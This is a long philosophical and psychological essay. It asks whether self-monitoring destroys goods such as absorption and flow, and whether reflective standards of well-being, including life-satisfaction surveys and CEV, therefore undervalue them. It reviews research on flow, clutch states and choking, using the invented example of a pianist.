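# Absorption, flow and play as goods that self-monitoring can destroy

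## What self-monitoring is, and why it might hide some goods from view

Self-monitoring means paying attention to oneself while acting or feeling, whether to one's movements, one's enjoyment or how one appears to others. Musicians, athletes and people deep in a game often describe their best hours as nearly free of it. Psychologists study such hours as absorption, in which an activity takes up so much attention that little is left for oneself, and as flow. Flow is Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for being absorbed in a challenging activity, feeling in control and finding the activity rewarding in itself. People usually work out what is good in their lives by stepping back and thinking about themselves, which may be a poor way to find goods that exist only while they aren't doing so, if there are such goods.

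In an invented case, Ana, an amateur pianist, sits down after supper and improvises for two hours. She begins with some chords she likes, follows a phrase that turns up in the left hand, loses it and finds a better one. She doesn't think about her fingers, or about whether she is having a nice evening. When she stops, it is past ten and her tea is cold. The next day a friend asks her how good those two hours were, from 0 to 10, and after some hesitation Ana says seven.

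It is hard to know what would make seven the right answer. Ana didn't rate the experience while she played, so she has to work out a number afterward from a few remembered passages, the pleasant tiredness she felt on closing the lid, and her general opinion of evenings at the piano. That number could be too low, too high or about right, but the worry is that for hours like these it will tend to be too low. Anyone who relies on answers like Ana's to find out what is good for people would then repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

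### Four kinds of self-monitoring

Ana could monitor herself in at least four ways, and they have less in common than the single word suggests.

A pianist can attend to her movements, such as the height of her wrist or the moment when her thumb passes under her third finger. Pianists do this when they learn a passage and mostly stop once they know it. People are not usually aware of such detail during skilled action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi give the example of someone who leaps for a ball. She knows that she is leaping and has a sense of what she can reach, without being aware of the angle of her leg.

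Ana could check her enjoyment, which means attending to a feeling. The check may be a passing thought, such as "this is going nicely", or a continuing effort to get the most out of the evening. In principle, she can do this without disturbing what her hands are doing.

If a neighbour stops on the stairs and a floorboard creaks, Ana could become aware of being watched and suddenly feel that she is playing to someone. On Jean-Paul Sartre's account, a person first meets another as someone for whom she herself is an object, and she feels this before she thinks about how she looks, though such thoughts often follow. Psychologists also distinguish this awareness from attention to feelings. In 1975 Allan Fenigstein, Michael Scheier and Arnold Buss published a questionnaire with separate items about attending to one's inner feelings and being aware of one's appearance. People's scores on the two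 sets are only modestly correlated, according to the encyclopedia entry *Self-Consciousness, Private Vs. Public*.

Ana could also judge her life, asking whether music deserves its place in it and whether she is satisfied with how things are going. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this life evaluation in its guidelines for national statisticians, and defines it as a reflective assessment of a person's life or some aspect of it. Ana nearly always makes such judgments when she is not playing. They cannot spoil an evening that is already over, but expecting to make them might, since someone who knows she will have to rate her evening may start rating it before it ends.

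Evidence about one of these kinds of self-monitoring does not apply to another without an argument. Suppose experiments showed that pianists stumble when they watch their fingers. One explanation would be that deliberate control disrupts movements that practice has made automatic. Enjoyment is not a movement that Ana executes step by step, so this explanation would give no reason to think that checking her enjoyment reduces it. Another explanation would be that attention is limited, so any attention Ana gives to herself is taken from the music. That would apply to checking enjoyment, but it would apply equally to doing mental arithmetic, so the damage would not be specific to self-monitoring. Neither explanation applies to a judgment that Ana makes a week later on the bus.

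### Awareness without monitoring

People would say Ana forgot herself, but she was still conscious and still knew who was playing. Phenomenologists, the philosophers who study experience as people live through it, call what remained pre-reflective self-awareness, a background sense of being the one who acts and feels, without any thought about oneself. Sartre's example was a man counting the dozen cigarettes in a case. His mind is on the cigarettes and perhaps not at all on the counting, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. If the friend had put her head round the door at nine o'clock and asked the same question, Ana would have answered just as readily that she was playing, without having to check.

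Edmund Husserl's favourite example was a melody. To hear a melody, a listener has to keep hold of the notes just past and expect some continuation, and she also keeps hold of her own hearing of those notes. On Husserl's analysis, then, following a tune already involves a background awareness of oneself following it. It is hard to see how an improviser could answer one phrase with another without that awareness.

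When Ana starts monitoring herself, her attention shifts from the music she was absorbed in to herself, her feelings or her life. Awareness of being watched is harder to classify because Sartre thought that it, like absorption, begins before any reflection. But even then, Ana has become an object in her own experience, which she wasn't before the floorboard creaked.

Psychologists have a related term, meta-awareness, for explicitly noticing what one is currently experiencing. A reader whose mind drifts to her holiday has a conscious daydream for some time before she notices that she is daydreaming. Ana could likewise enjoy herself for forty minutes before noticing that she was, if she noticed at all. Checking one's enjoyment is a way to bring about meta-awareness deliberately.

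If feelings were conscious only while people monitored them, an unmonitored hour would contain no felt enjoyment to undervalue. Some philosophers hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a higher-order state about it. Phenomenologists object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts, that the higher-order state would need another to make it conscious, and so on without end. David Rosenthal replies that the higher-order state can itself be unconscious. The phenomenologists then find it mysterious that one unconscious state could make another conscious by being about it. The dispute matters less for Ana's case than one might expect, because even on Rosenthal's theory she can enjoy the music without deliberately inspecting anything. Hubert Dreyfus's view is more of a problem, because he held that a totally absorbed person ceases to be a subject altogether.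 If that were so, it would be unclear for whom the two hours were good.

### The argument

A reflective value target is a standard of what is good for people, based on their considered judgments about themselves. These can be the judgments they actually make or the ones they would make under better conditions. Life-satisfaction surveys, in which people rate their lives as a whole, are the everyday version, and by the OECD's count close to 90% of its member countries ran them by 2023. On a full-information account, what is good for Ana is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and rational. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports that John Stuart Mill helped inspire this view and that Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, among others, elaborated or endorsed it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a target known as CEV, under which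 a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes agreed.

The suspicion about Ana's seven then becomes an argument against all three:

1. Some goods vanish or shrink while people monitor themselves.
2. Whoever applies a reflective value target learns what is good for people from judgments that those people make, or would make, in reflection.
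3. People who judge in reflection miss or discount what was good in the unmonitored state.
4. Their errors run mostly one way, towards too low a value.

If all four hold, anyone who uses such a target will systematically undervalue the goods in question.

The conclusion would follow from the other three premises without premise 1, even though premise 1 looks central. If Ana's next-day answer is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask her while she plays. The argument includes premise 1 because it gives us reason to fear that asking would damage what we wanted to learn about.

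It also concerns a different activity from premise 2. Monitoring that harms a good as it happens must be one of the first three kinds, whereas reflective value targets rest on the fourth. Premise 3 has to connect the two, and it does not follow from premise 1. Nobody can watch herself in dreamless sleep, yet people easily recognise, on reflection, that sleep is good for them. Ana might sensibly say of her evening, "I can't tell you much about it, but I'd like more of those."

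Phenomenologists' work on reflection gives premise 3 limited support. They argue that reflection always begins slightly after the experience does, because the experience must already be there for anyone to turn to it, and that it brings "a gain and a loss". Reflection transforms the experience rather than copying it. But Husserl, Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty also thought that reflection remains answerable to the original experience, and that the transformation is what makes reflection worth doing. Premise 3 holds only if what Ana loses when she reflects includes a good share of what made the evening good, and she fails to allow for the loss.

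Defenders of idealised targets can also reply that an ideally informed Ana would know exactly what the two hours were like, including whatever the actual Ana forgot or never noticed. According to Sobel, the reason for idealising people's desires is that information and experience would give them a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Premise 3 could therefore be true of the surveys but false of full-information accounts and CEV.

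Only premise 4 turns error into bias. Suppose a thousand people spent Ana's evening, and each person's hours were in truth worth an eight. If half reported a six and half a ten, every answer would be wrong but the average would still be eight. If half reported a six and the rest an eight, the average would drop to seven, and surveying more people would not correct it. Errors in either direction are plausible. A person may mark the evening down because it left no recording and no story to tell, or mark it up because she is pleased to have spent it at the piano instead of in front of a screen. But if people in reflection marked every good down by the same amount, the order of goods would stay the same, and a government or an AI choosing between them would choose as before. Undervaluation therefore matters in practice only if absorbed hours lose more than their rivals do, such as a promotion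 or a finished marathon, which people can easily recall and explain.

### Three ways premise 1 could hold

A good such as absorption might exclude self-monitoring by definition. If absorption is attention so taken up by something else that little remains for oneself, then Ana is not absorbed while she is watching herself closely. No experiment could overturn this, because it follows from the definition, but it leaves open whether absorption was what made her evening good. Perhaps the music did, or the rest from her worries, and those might survive a fair amount of checking. The definition also allows degrees of absorption and leaves a little attention for oneself, so Ana can glance at the clock and still be absorbed.

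On a causal reading, monitoring and the good can exist together, but monitoring tends to weaken the good. For example, Ana asks herself whether she is enjoying this, and the next few bars go flat. The causal claim can be tested. The effect may depend on the kind of monitoring, how often she does it, how well she plays and her personality, and practice might remove it. For some people and some pleasures, monitoring might even strengthen the good, as when somebody enjoys a meal more because they notice how good it is.

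On another, deflationary reading, monitoring changes only the report of the experience. Ana, interrupted at nine o'clock, thinks about what a really good evening would be like, adopts a stricter standard and says six, though she is enjoying herself as much as before. Premise 1 is then false, because only her rating has dropped, by two or three points. The conclusion may still be true, since premises 2 to 4 can hold without premise 1, but the remedy is different, because researchers could keep asking people during the activity and correct their answers. Ana would say six on the causal reading too, so to tell the two readings apart, researchers need evidence besides her answer, such as how she plays after the interruption, how soon she stops, or whether she is back at the piano the following night.

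The philosopher Peter Railton, who defends a full-information account in *Moral Realism* (1986), saw a version of this difficulty in his own theory. He wrote in a footnote that giving a person the knowledge she needs to judge her interests may change her in ways that alter those interests, and that even reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses. He thought this showed the need for a "perturbation theory" but was not sufficient ground for scepticism. Such a theory would explain how measuring disturbs what is measured, so that an investigator could correct for the disturbance. To correct Ana's seven, it would have to give both the size and the direction of the error.

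## Flow: what it is and whether the self disappears in it

Much of what psychologists know about forgetting oneself in an activity comes from research on flow. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began this research in the 1970s to find out why people commit themselves to activities that bring no obvious outside reward. He interviewed hundreds of experts, including climbers, dancers and writers, who described being absorbed in much the same way. Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya, in *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states*, quote a dancer who told him "I just float along, having fun" and a writer who felt that the fingers, not the brain, were doing the work. Most of these people had spent much of their lives on an activity they had chosen, but few participants in later laboratory studies had that history with their tasks.

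Psychologists now usually give flow nine components, which the philosopher Shepherd, in *Flow and the dynamics of conscious thought*, goes through in turn. Three of them describe the situation and count as preconditions. The person's skill matches the difficulty of the task, her goals are clear, and she can tell straight away how she is doing. If the task is too hard for her she is likely to become anxious, and if it is too easy she gets bored. The other six describe the state itself:

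- She concentrates fully on the activity.
- Her action and awareness merge, so that she is aware of what she is doing but not of her own awareness of it.
- She loses reflective self-consciousness.
- She feels in control.
- Time seems to pass more quickly than usual.
- The activity is autotelic, which means that she finds it rewarding in itself.

Ana, the pianist who improvised for two hours after supper, had most of these. She heard the result of every phrase at once, and her tea went cold, which suggests that she lost track of time. Her goals were less clear, because an improviser works out what she is trying to do as she goes along. We also can't be sure how much she enjoyed playing at the time. In *Go with the flow*, Van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2020) point out that researchers mostly ask about mood afterwards, when people may report satisfaction with an experience that felt more like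 drive while it lasted. Csikszentmihalyi thought that people in flow are too involved to feel happy.

Researchers disagree about which components of flow are preconditions for it. *Physiological assessment of the psychological flow state using wearable devices* (2025) includes concentration among them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme by Stavrou and Zervas that treats both concentration and the sense of control as preconditions, and loss of self-consciousness as a consequence of flow. If that scheme is right, a person could in principle be in flow without losing self-consciousness.

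### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure flow almost entirely by questionnaire, usually after the activity. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* (Khoshnoud, Alvarez Igarzábal and Wittmann, 2020) observes that stopping someone to fill in a questionnaire probably breaks the flow. The answers also can't show how long the flow lasted.

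Questionnaires also differ in what they cover. The Flow State Scale, which sport psychologists favour, has questions on each of the nine components. The Flow Short Scale leaves out whether the activity was rewarding in itself, and its items fall into two groups, one about how fluently the activity went and one about absorption. Two of the studies that Harris and colleagues reviewed used questions about involvement and enjoyment as a stand-in for flow.

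Many researchers then average the answers into one number. *Purpose under pressure*, a 2026 study of elite athletes, averaged every item of the updated Flow State Scale and did not look at the components separately. Suppose a runner rates eight components at 5 out of 5 but gives loss of self-consciousness a 1, because she worried throughout the run about how she looked. Her average is about 4.6. Another runner rates all nine components at 4, so she counts as less deeply in flow than the first, even though she mostly lost her self-consciousness and the first runner did not. One defence of averaging is that people who score high on some items tend to score high on the rest, as they did in the 2026 study. But people who have just run well may give every item a higher rating, which would produce the same pattern.

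Shepherd worries that many papers about "flow" are about quite different things. In 2019, Marty-Dugas and Smilek proposed to solve this problem by defining flow as "deep, effortless concentration" and sorting everything else into what leads to it and what follows from it. Shepherd welcomes the attempt at clarity but doubts that effortless concentration is any easier to measure. He also thinks that if the other components reliably occur with it, somebody still has to explain why. Concentration alone also doesn't make an experience good, since a terrified person may be completely immersed in her fear.

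The choice between these definitions matters for the argument about self-monitoring. Losing self-consciousness helps to define flow on the nine-component list, while Marty-Dugas and Smilek's proposal treats it as at most a likely result of concentrating hard. An average flow score can also be high without it. So we can learn little about self-forgetting from a correlation between flow and another measure, such as well-being or winning, until we know which questions the researchers asked and how they combined the answers.

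### What people lose when they lose themselves

Psychologists describe the loss of self-consciousness in several ways. Jeanne Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi wrote of losing awareness of oneself "as a social actor", which would mean that Ana no longer thinks about how she comes across. Van der Linden and colleagues include this and add a low level of self-reflection in general. Others have written only that people lose awareness of themselves. Taken literally, this would mean that Ana no longer knows she is the one playing.

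Csikszentmihalyi also described flow as a merging of action and awareness, and said that it breaks off as soon as a person starts to perceive her activity from outside. Shepherd suggests that this merging may be the same thing as the loss of self-consciousness, since someone who reflects on her own awareness is, at least implicitly, aware of herself. Both descriptions rule out checking one's enjoyment and picturing how one looks to others, but neither clearly rules out attention to one's movements. Csikszentmihalyi held that people in flow are very aware of their actions, and a climber may well be absorbed in exactly where her foot goes. So if attention to one's movements does harm, the definition of flow doesn't explain why.

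It is also puzzling that people report losing their sense of self in flow. Part of having a sense of self is feeling that one causes one's own movements, and in flow the movements go just as the person intends, so flow might be expected to strengthen the sense of self. Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024) try to explain these reports in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*.

One account of flow uses active inference, a theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. A climber who reaches for a hold predicts the feel of rock under her fingers, and her arm moves until she feels it. Each prediction also has a precision, which is its weight relative to other predictions and incoming sensations.

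A skilled climber on a suitable route relies heavily on her predictions of what each movement will feel like and which movement comes next. She has little need to experiment, and mostly takes the best opportunity in front of her. The route is also hard enough to need all her attention. Together these two conditions shorten her planning, so that she no longer considers what she might do instead or what she will do next week.

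On this account, a person who plans next year's holiday often pictures herself on the beach, and so becomes an object in her own thought. When she stops thinking about other times, she loses this picture of herself, along with general thoughts about what kind of person she is. Bodily self-awareness remains. The climber feels her body as the thing that is acting and is aware of the rock through it, without thinking about her body or herself. Phenomenologists call this pre-reflective self-awareness, and Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues propose that the merging of action and awareness is simply what this self-awareness feels like.

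Some interviews fit the account well. A dancer said of flow, "I do not need to think a few steps ahead." But the theory was built to fit descriptions like this one, so they can't independently test it. Chess is harder to explain, because Csikszentmihalyi counted absorbed chess players among his clearest cases of flow, and they think many moves ahead. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues doubt that anyone can plan without experiencing herself as an object, yet a player working out what happens if the bishop takes the knight seems to be thinking about the board. The account could be narrowed to claim only that people in flow stop planning about themselves. It would then be a less impressive explanation, because a shorter planning horizon would no longer be what removes the self.

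*For-me-ness* (2026) contains an objection to the claim that bodily self-awareness remains during absorption. Someone who has driven home on autopilot says afterwards that *she* drove. According to the objection, she may be inferring this from the fact that her body was at the wheel, and may have had no feeling of "mineness" on the road. The paper concedes that reports can't show that the feeling was absent either. The question of self-monitoring doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because both sides agree that the absorbed person isn't thinking about herself. The dispute matters more for Dreyfus's claim that a totally absorbed person stops being a subject.

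### What brain scans add

The most systematic brain research on flow comes from Martin Ulrich and his colleagues in Ulm, who scan people while they do mental arithmetic. In *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* (Ulrich, Niemann and Grön, 2022), 41 male students added numbers in their heads, with up to ten seconds for each sum. In the "boredom" condition, they added a single digit to a number just over a hundred. In the "flow" condition, the computer made the sums a level harder after every correct answer and a level easier after every mistake. In the "overload" condition, the sums started three levels higher and never got easier than that. Each student did nine 30-second blocks of each condition.

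In the group's first study, published in 2014, 27 students worked in three-minute blocks. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead that is active when people think about themselves, was less active in the flow condition than in either of the others. Activity also fell in the amygdala, which the researchers linked to lower anxiety. *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network* (Barnett and Vasiu, 2026) reports that they found the same drop in the medial prefrontal cortex in a second group of 23 men, and again in the 41 students. The result therefore seems solid for students doing arithmetic.

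The dip is harder to interpret, because the students in the flow condition may have daydreamed less without monitoring themselves any less. The medial prefrontal cortex belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people's minds wander. A student adding 3 to 104 has time to daydream, and a student facing sums that are far too hard may give up and daydream too. Many daydreams are about oneself, but worrying about tomorrow's exam is different from checking whether one is enjoying the sums.

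The students also may not have been in flow. A rule that makes sums harder after each right answer and easier after each wrong one tends to settle at a difficulty where people get about half of them wrong. The students reported more flow in this condition than in the other two, but one of those was tedious and the other made failure nearly certain. Durcan and colleagues argue more generally that laboratory tasks may not produce flow, since the researchers choose the activity, participants often have no attachment to it, and sessions are short. Sessions in game studies last about twelve minutes on average. They cite a meta-analysis in which the match between challenge and skill correlated with flow more than twice as strongly in leisure as in work or education.

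Barnett and Vasiu reviewed nine imaging studies and argue that during flow, core regions of the default mode network are quieter, but the network does not shut off entirely. They also argue that it is more strongly coupled with the executive control network, which supports focused effort, meaning that activity in the two networks rises and falls together. They suggest that this lets people produce ideas freely and select among them at the same time, which would fit what Ana was doing. Stronger coupling during flow is still a hypothesis, however, because the evidence for it comes from two studies of creativity that did not measure flow. In one, people thought up unusual uses for everyday objects. In the other, people lay at rest in the scanner, and the researchers used their brain connectivity to predict how creative they were.

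Findings about control also conflict. In the arithmetic experiments, regions at the side of the prefrontal cortex were more active during flow. When 32 jazz guitarists improvised with electrodes on their scalps, frontal activity fell during the takes in which they felt most in flow. Barnett and Vasiu think that skill may explain the difference, because an expert can let go of control that a student doing sums still needs. That is plausible, but the arithmetic and jazz studies also differ in task, recording method and almost everything else.

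Even better brain scans would not settle what flow is like. To link a pattern of brain activity to forgetting oneself, researchers have to compare it with what people report afterwards. Khoshnoud and colleagues hope for a physiological measure that would avoid interrupting people, but researchers would first have to calibrate it against the reports it was meant to replace. We also can't infer from a quiet medial prefrontal cortex whether a bodily sense of self was still there, because that sense doesn't involve thinking about oneself.

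### Whether flow improves performance

Athletes and coaches are interested in flow largely because they think it improves performance. Harris and colleagues pooled 22 studies of sport and computer games, leaving out any in which players rated their own performance. Flow and performance correlated at 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.38), which means they shared about 10% of their variance. The correlation was almost the same for sport and games. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature.

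None of the 22 studies could show which way the causation runs. Flow may help people play well, playing well may put them in flow, or success may change how people remember the experience. In a 1991 experiment that Harris and colleagues describe, researchers told participants they had done well at a tracking task, regardless of how well they had actually done. These participants then rated themselves as having been more focused and confident. Most flow studies are open to the same distortion, since players usually fill in the questionnaire when they already know the result.

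In three studies of marathon runners, flow during the race had no relation to finishing time, but in one of the studies, runners who had experienced more flow in training ran faster in the race. The researchers' explanation was that people who experience flow while training train more often. If so, flow improves performance mainly by leading people to do the activity more often.

The clearest evidence that flow and good performance don't always go together is from Kennedy, Miele and Metcalfe (2014), in *The cognitive antecedents and motivational consequences*. Participants played a computer game in which they had to catch Xs and avoid Os as both scrolled down the screen. Each round lasted 20 seconds and ran at one of seven speeds. After each round, participants rated how much they had been "in the zone" and how well they thought they had done. They felt most in the zone at medium speeds,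 as the idea of matching challenge to skill predicts. At any given speed, they also felt more in the zone when they believed they had done well, whether or not they had. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2016), in *The relation between the sense of agency and the experience of flow*, reanalysed the data and estimated this effect at about 11 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation in a person's judgment of their own performance.

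Some of this may be due to the instructions, which described being in the zone as a feeling that "everything is going your way". A participant could reasonably have taken the question to be partly about how well she was doing. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that flow is free of monitoring. A player who believes she is doing well has kept some track of how she is doing, and immediate feedback is one of the preconditions of flow anyway. I think the best reading of this evidence is that people in flow attend to how the activity is going and not to themselves. Ana notices that a phrase has come out well, but doesn't go on to consider what that implies about her as a pianist.

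Vuorre and Metcalfe also tested whether flow is the same thing as the sense of control, one of its supposed components. They asked 25 students to rate both while playing this game. As the game got faster, the students felt less and less in control, but their flow rose at first and fell only at the higher speeds.

Some activities may even go better when flow is interrupted. Shepherd points out that improvisers tend to move in and out of flow, alternating free play with planning and deliberate control, and he cites the philosopher Barbara Montero's observation that good writers repeatedly question what they are doing. A musician who only played what flowed easily might never get any better. Flow is still a good, and Csikszentmihalyi disliked the habit of valuing it for what people can accomplish with it. But Ana can't tell how good her evening was from how well she played, because the two are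 only loosely connected.

### Clutch states

Athletes also prize a state that they enter on purpose, which Christian Swann and his colleagues call "clutch". They describe clutch as "making it happen" and flow as "letting it happen". The British Psychological Society's *Elite golfers describe their experiences of being in the zone* (2016) reports that ten male golfers described both states in interviews with Swann's team. All ten had recently won or played extremely well in top European competitions. In a later summary published by Southern Cross University, researchers quote a marathon runner who had been in both states and said it was "like two different races". They explain that they spoke to athletes within hours or days of an exceptional performance, instead of months or years later, when the athletes might have mixed up their memories of the two states.

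Clutch is a hard case for the view that people are at their best when they forget themselves. A runner might see, two kilometres from the finish, that she can still beat her best time. She decides to push, checks her breathing, tells herself to keep her shoulders down and holds the pace to the line. She monitors her body and her progress throughout the part of the race she is proudest of, and she does better because the result matters, rather than choking.

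The interviews leave two questions open that affect how much this proves. The first is whether the athletes remain self-conscious throughout, since effort can be deliberate without being self-conscious. Once the runner has decided to push, she may think only of the woman in front, so that a moment of self-monitoring is followed by two kilometres without any. The second is why athletes value clutch. They may value the experience itself, or they may value the win and remember the experience fondly because of it. Clutch rivals flow as something good in itself only if they value the experience itself.

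The interviewing method is another reason for caution. In a 2017 study that Shepherd quotes, interviewers asked athletes whether they knew the terms "flow" and "clutch" and what they understood by them, then judged which state the athletes had been in. The distinction may be real, but the findings partly reflect the researchers' own categories. If it is real, some laboratory experiments on "flow" may have measured a state in which people were working hard and knew it. Durcan and colleagues note that games like Tetris, which set both the goal and the pace, fit the definition of clutch better than that of flow.

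### Part, cause or effect

The first premise of the argument about Ana was that some goods vanish or shrink while people monitor themselves. Whether flow, the obvious candidate, is one of these goods depends on how the absence of self-monitoring relates to flow's other features.

If self-forgetting is part of flow by definition, the premise is true of flow but not very informative. A runner who has the other eight components and worries about how she looks is then not fully in flow, but she may be enjoying herself just as much. *Flow as the mediating mechanism in marathon events* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt self-forgetting belongs on the list of components. Researchers could use the existing questionnaires, with the nine scores kept separate, to check whether people who report everything except self-forgetting enjoy the activity less or are slower to come back to it.

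The absence of self-monitoring may instead be an effect of flow. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues hold that a demanding task takes up a person's attention, and thoughts about herself drop out as a result. Self-monitoring would then often be a sign that flow has already ended. For example, running out of ideas may lead Ana to start wondering whether she is enjoying herself. Csikszentmihalyi remarked that flow stops the moment people look at themselves from outside. This doesn't show which change causes the other, because his interviewees would have noticed both together, whichever came first.

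The premise gives Ana a reason not to check only if self-monitoring can itself end flow or keep it from starting. To show that it can, researchers have to change what people attend to. In one experiment in the review by Harris and colleagues, thirty-three people drove a simulated racing car with instructions to focus either internally, on their own movements, or externally, on the effects of those movements. They reported more flow when they focused externally, although they didn't drive any faster. This is some evidence that the focus of attention affects flow, and it fits the rest of the research in separating flow from performance. But the difference could arise because attention to oneself reduces flow or because attention to the road increases it, and drivers told to concentrate on the road may have found it natural to report being absorbed.

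A stricter test would be to interrupt some people with a question about themselves and others with an equally demanding question about something else, and measure how long each group took to become absorbed again. If both took equally long, the delay would be due to the interruption itself, and a phone call would disrupt Ana's absorption as much as asking herself whether she was happy.

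## Choking: what happens when skilled people watch their own movements

Most experiments that change what skilled people attend to have measured how well they then perform, and few have measured flow. Psychologists ran many of these experiments to explain choking, performing clearly below one's ability because of pressure to do well. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, by Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, quotes a cricketer whose bowling had suddenly deteriorated and who had "never experienced anything so terrifying".

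Suppose Ana's friend talks her into playing at a birthday party, in front of twenty people. She starts with a waltz she has known by heart for fifteen years, and then she improvises. Near the end of the waltz, she misses a fast run that she never misses at home. It is puzzling that she played worse, because she wanted to play well even more than usual.

### How attention could break up a practised movement

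When Ana first learned the run, she had to think about which finger came next and when to pass her thumb under. She kept these instructions in working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. After a few hundred repetitions, the parts joined into a single procedure. She now starts it with one decision and plays to the end without further attention. Psychologists call such a skill proceduralised.

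According to the explicit-monitoring theory of choking, pressure undoes this. Ana becomes nervous and self-conscious and wants to get the run right, so she starts to pay attention to her fingers and steer them, which requires her to split the procedure into its old parts. She then has to start each part separately, which slows her down and lets her make mistakes between parts that she couldn't make when the run was one unit. Her conscious knowledge of the run is also incomplete, because she has never put most of it into words.

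The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed an early version of this theory in 1984 and supported it with six experiments. In three of them, people performed worse when they paid more attention to the process of performing. In the other three, implicit competition, a cash reward or an audience made people perform worse. Both sets of results fit the theory, but they don't show that pressure harms performance by turning attention inward, because an audience could harm it in some other way.

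Baumeister also found that habitually self-conscious people choked less than others, which is surprising if self-consciousness causes choking. He attributed this to their practice at performing while self-conscious. If he is right, Ana, who rarely thinks about how she comes across, would be more likely to choke at the party than a friend who thinks about it all the time. But the finding is not secure. When 66 people later shot basketball free throws under pressure, the more self-conscious players were more likely to choke.

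Richard Masters gave a different account in 1992, which he later developed as reinvestment theory. He thought that performers under pressure try to control their movements with the rules they learned as beginners, which someone who never learned any rules couldn't do. Ana would be more likely to choke than an equally good self-taught pianist if she had a teacher who talked constantly about wrists and elbows.

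The two accounts lead to opposite advice. Masters recommended learning a skill under distraction, so that the learner never forms explicit rules about it. If Baumeister is right, Ana would do better to practise while feeling self-conscious, for example by inviting the neighbours in.

### Beilock and Carr's golfers

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared these kinds of practice in four experiments on golf putting in 2001. Beilock reprinted the experiments in *When Performance Fails* (2003), alongside new ones on arithmetic.

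They first checked whether good golfers really putt without attending to the steps. If so, the golfers should remember little about any particular putt. Members of a university golf team and students new to golf each took 70 putts at a target 1.5 metres away. Both groups described the steps in a typical putt and later, when asked without warning, the steps in the putt they had just taken. The team members listed about eight steps for a typical putt but fewer than six for the latest one. The beginners listed fewer than six for a typical putt and nearly eight for the latest.

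In the second experiment, some of the golfers used a putter with an S-shaped shaft and odd weights. Experienced players putted less accurately with it. They also remembered about twelve steps, compared with seven for experienced players using an ordinary club. Beginners remembered about nine steps with either club. Beilock and Carr concluded that the strange club had forced the experienced players to attend to their movements again.

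Neither of these experiments involved pressure. In the third, 54 students with little or no golf experience each took 270 practice putts under one of three conditions. Some practised normally. Others repeated the word "cognition" whenever they heard it on a tape of spoken words. The rest putted in front of a video camera, and the experimenter told them that golf teachers and coaches would study the film. Everyone then took 18 ordinary putts and 18 under pressure. The experimenter created the pressure by offering $5 for a 20% improvement, provided that a partner improved as much, and saying that the partner already had.

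Under pressure, the students who had practised normally or with the tape putted less accurately. Those who had practised in front of the camera did slightly better than before, though that improvement could have been chance. Another 54 students went through the same three kinds of practice with alphabet arithmetic, in which they judged sums such as A + 2 = C. None of these groups choked, and all answered faster under pressure. Beilock and Carr argued that people either count through the alphabet or recall the answer, and that in both cases the answer passes through working memory, so there is no hidden procedure for attention to disrupt.

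The fourth experiment added a pressure test early in practice. After 27 putts, pressure made students more accurate, whether they had practised with the tape or the camera. After another 225 putts, it made the tape group less accurate and the camera group clearly more accurate. The explicit-monitoring theory predicts this, since beginners have to attend to the steps anyway and may benefit from doing so more carefully.

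These results support the theory, but the people who choked were students who had taken at most a few hundred putts, not experts. The golf team, whose patchy memories suggested that they putted automatically, never took the pressure test. Ana has played her run thousands of times. That practice may make it harder to disrupt than the students' putting, or it may have made more of the run automatic, so that attention could disrupt more of it.

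The benefit of practising on camera also has more than one explanation, and Beilock and Carr's design can't separate them. Students who putted on film for 270 trials got used to paying attention to their movements, but they also got used to feeling nervous. If Ana recorded herself every evening for a month and then played the waltz well at the party, she might have learned to watch her fingers without disturbing them, or she might have stopped minding the nerves.

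In their study, the students who learned under distraction choked, which seems to count against Masters. But the target word came up only about every eight seconds, so these students had plenty of time to work out rules about putting.

### Being watched and having something to lose

According to the rival distraction theory, Ana misses the run because she is thinking about the guests. Worries take up working memory and leave too little for the task. On this account, which came out of research on exam nerves, Ana pays too little attention to her playing rather than too much.

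Beilock's own arithmetic experiments support it. Students judged whether the difference between two numbers divides evenly by a third number. Pressure made them worse at difficult problems that were new to them, but not at difficult problems they had already solved 50 times, presumably because they could remember those answers instead of working them out. People can therefore choke on tasks that have never become automatic. In more recent self-administered online experiments, though, beginners who practised either this arithmetic or golf putting did not choke, perhaps because it is hard to put people under pressure through a screen.

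Lewis and Linder found in 1997 that golfers under pressure did better if they counted backward from 100 while they putted. This seems to count against the theory that pressure makes golfers choke by distracting them, since a further distraction should have made them putt worse. But counting backward makes it harder to worry as well as harder to monitor one's wrists, so it could have helped whether the golfers were choking from worry or from self-monitoring.

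Christensen and colleagues argue that psychologists have not fairly tested the distraction theory of choking in sport. Researchers usually test it by adding a neutral task, such as listening for a word, and find that skilled players cope. But such a task isn't threatening, and on more recent versions of the theory, anxiety draws attention towards the threat and makes it harder to ignore. Ana could probably play the waltz while listening for the word "cognition", and still lose her place when she saw her old teacher in the second row.

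DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Choking Under Pressure*, proposed that each theory is right about a different kind of pressure. A performer who is being watched attends to the steps of her performance, which harms skills that have become automatic. When a reward depends on the result, she worries about it, and this harms tasks that need working memory.

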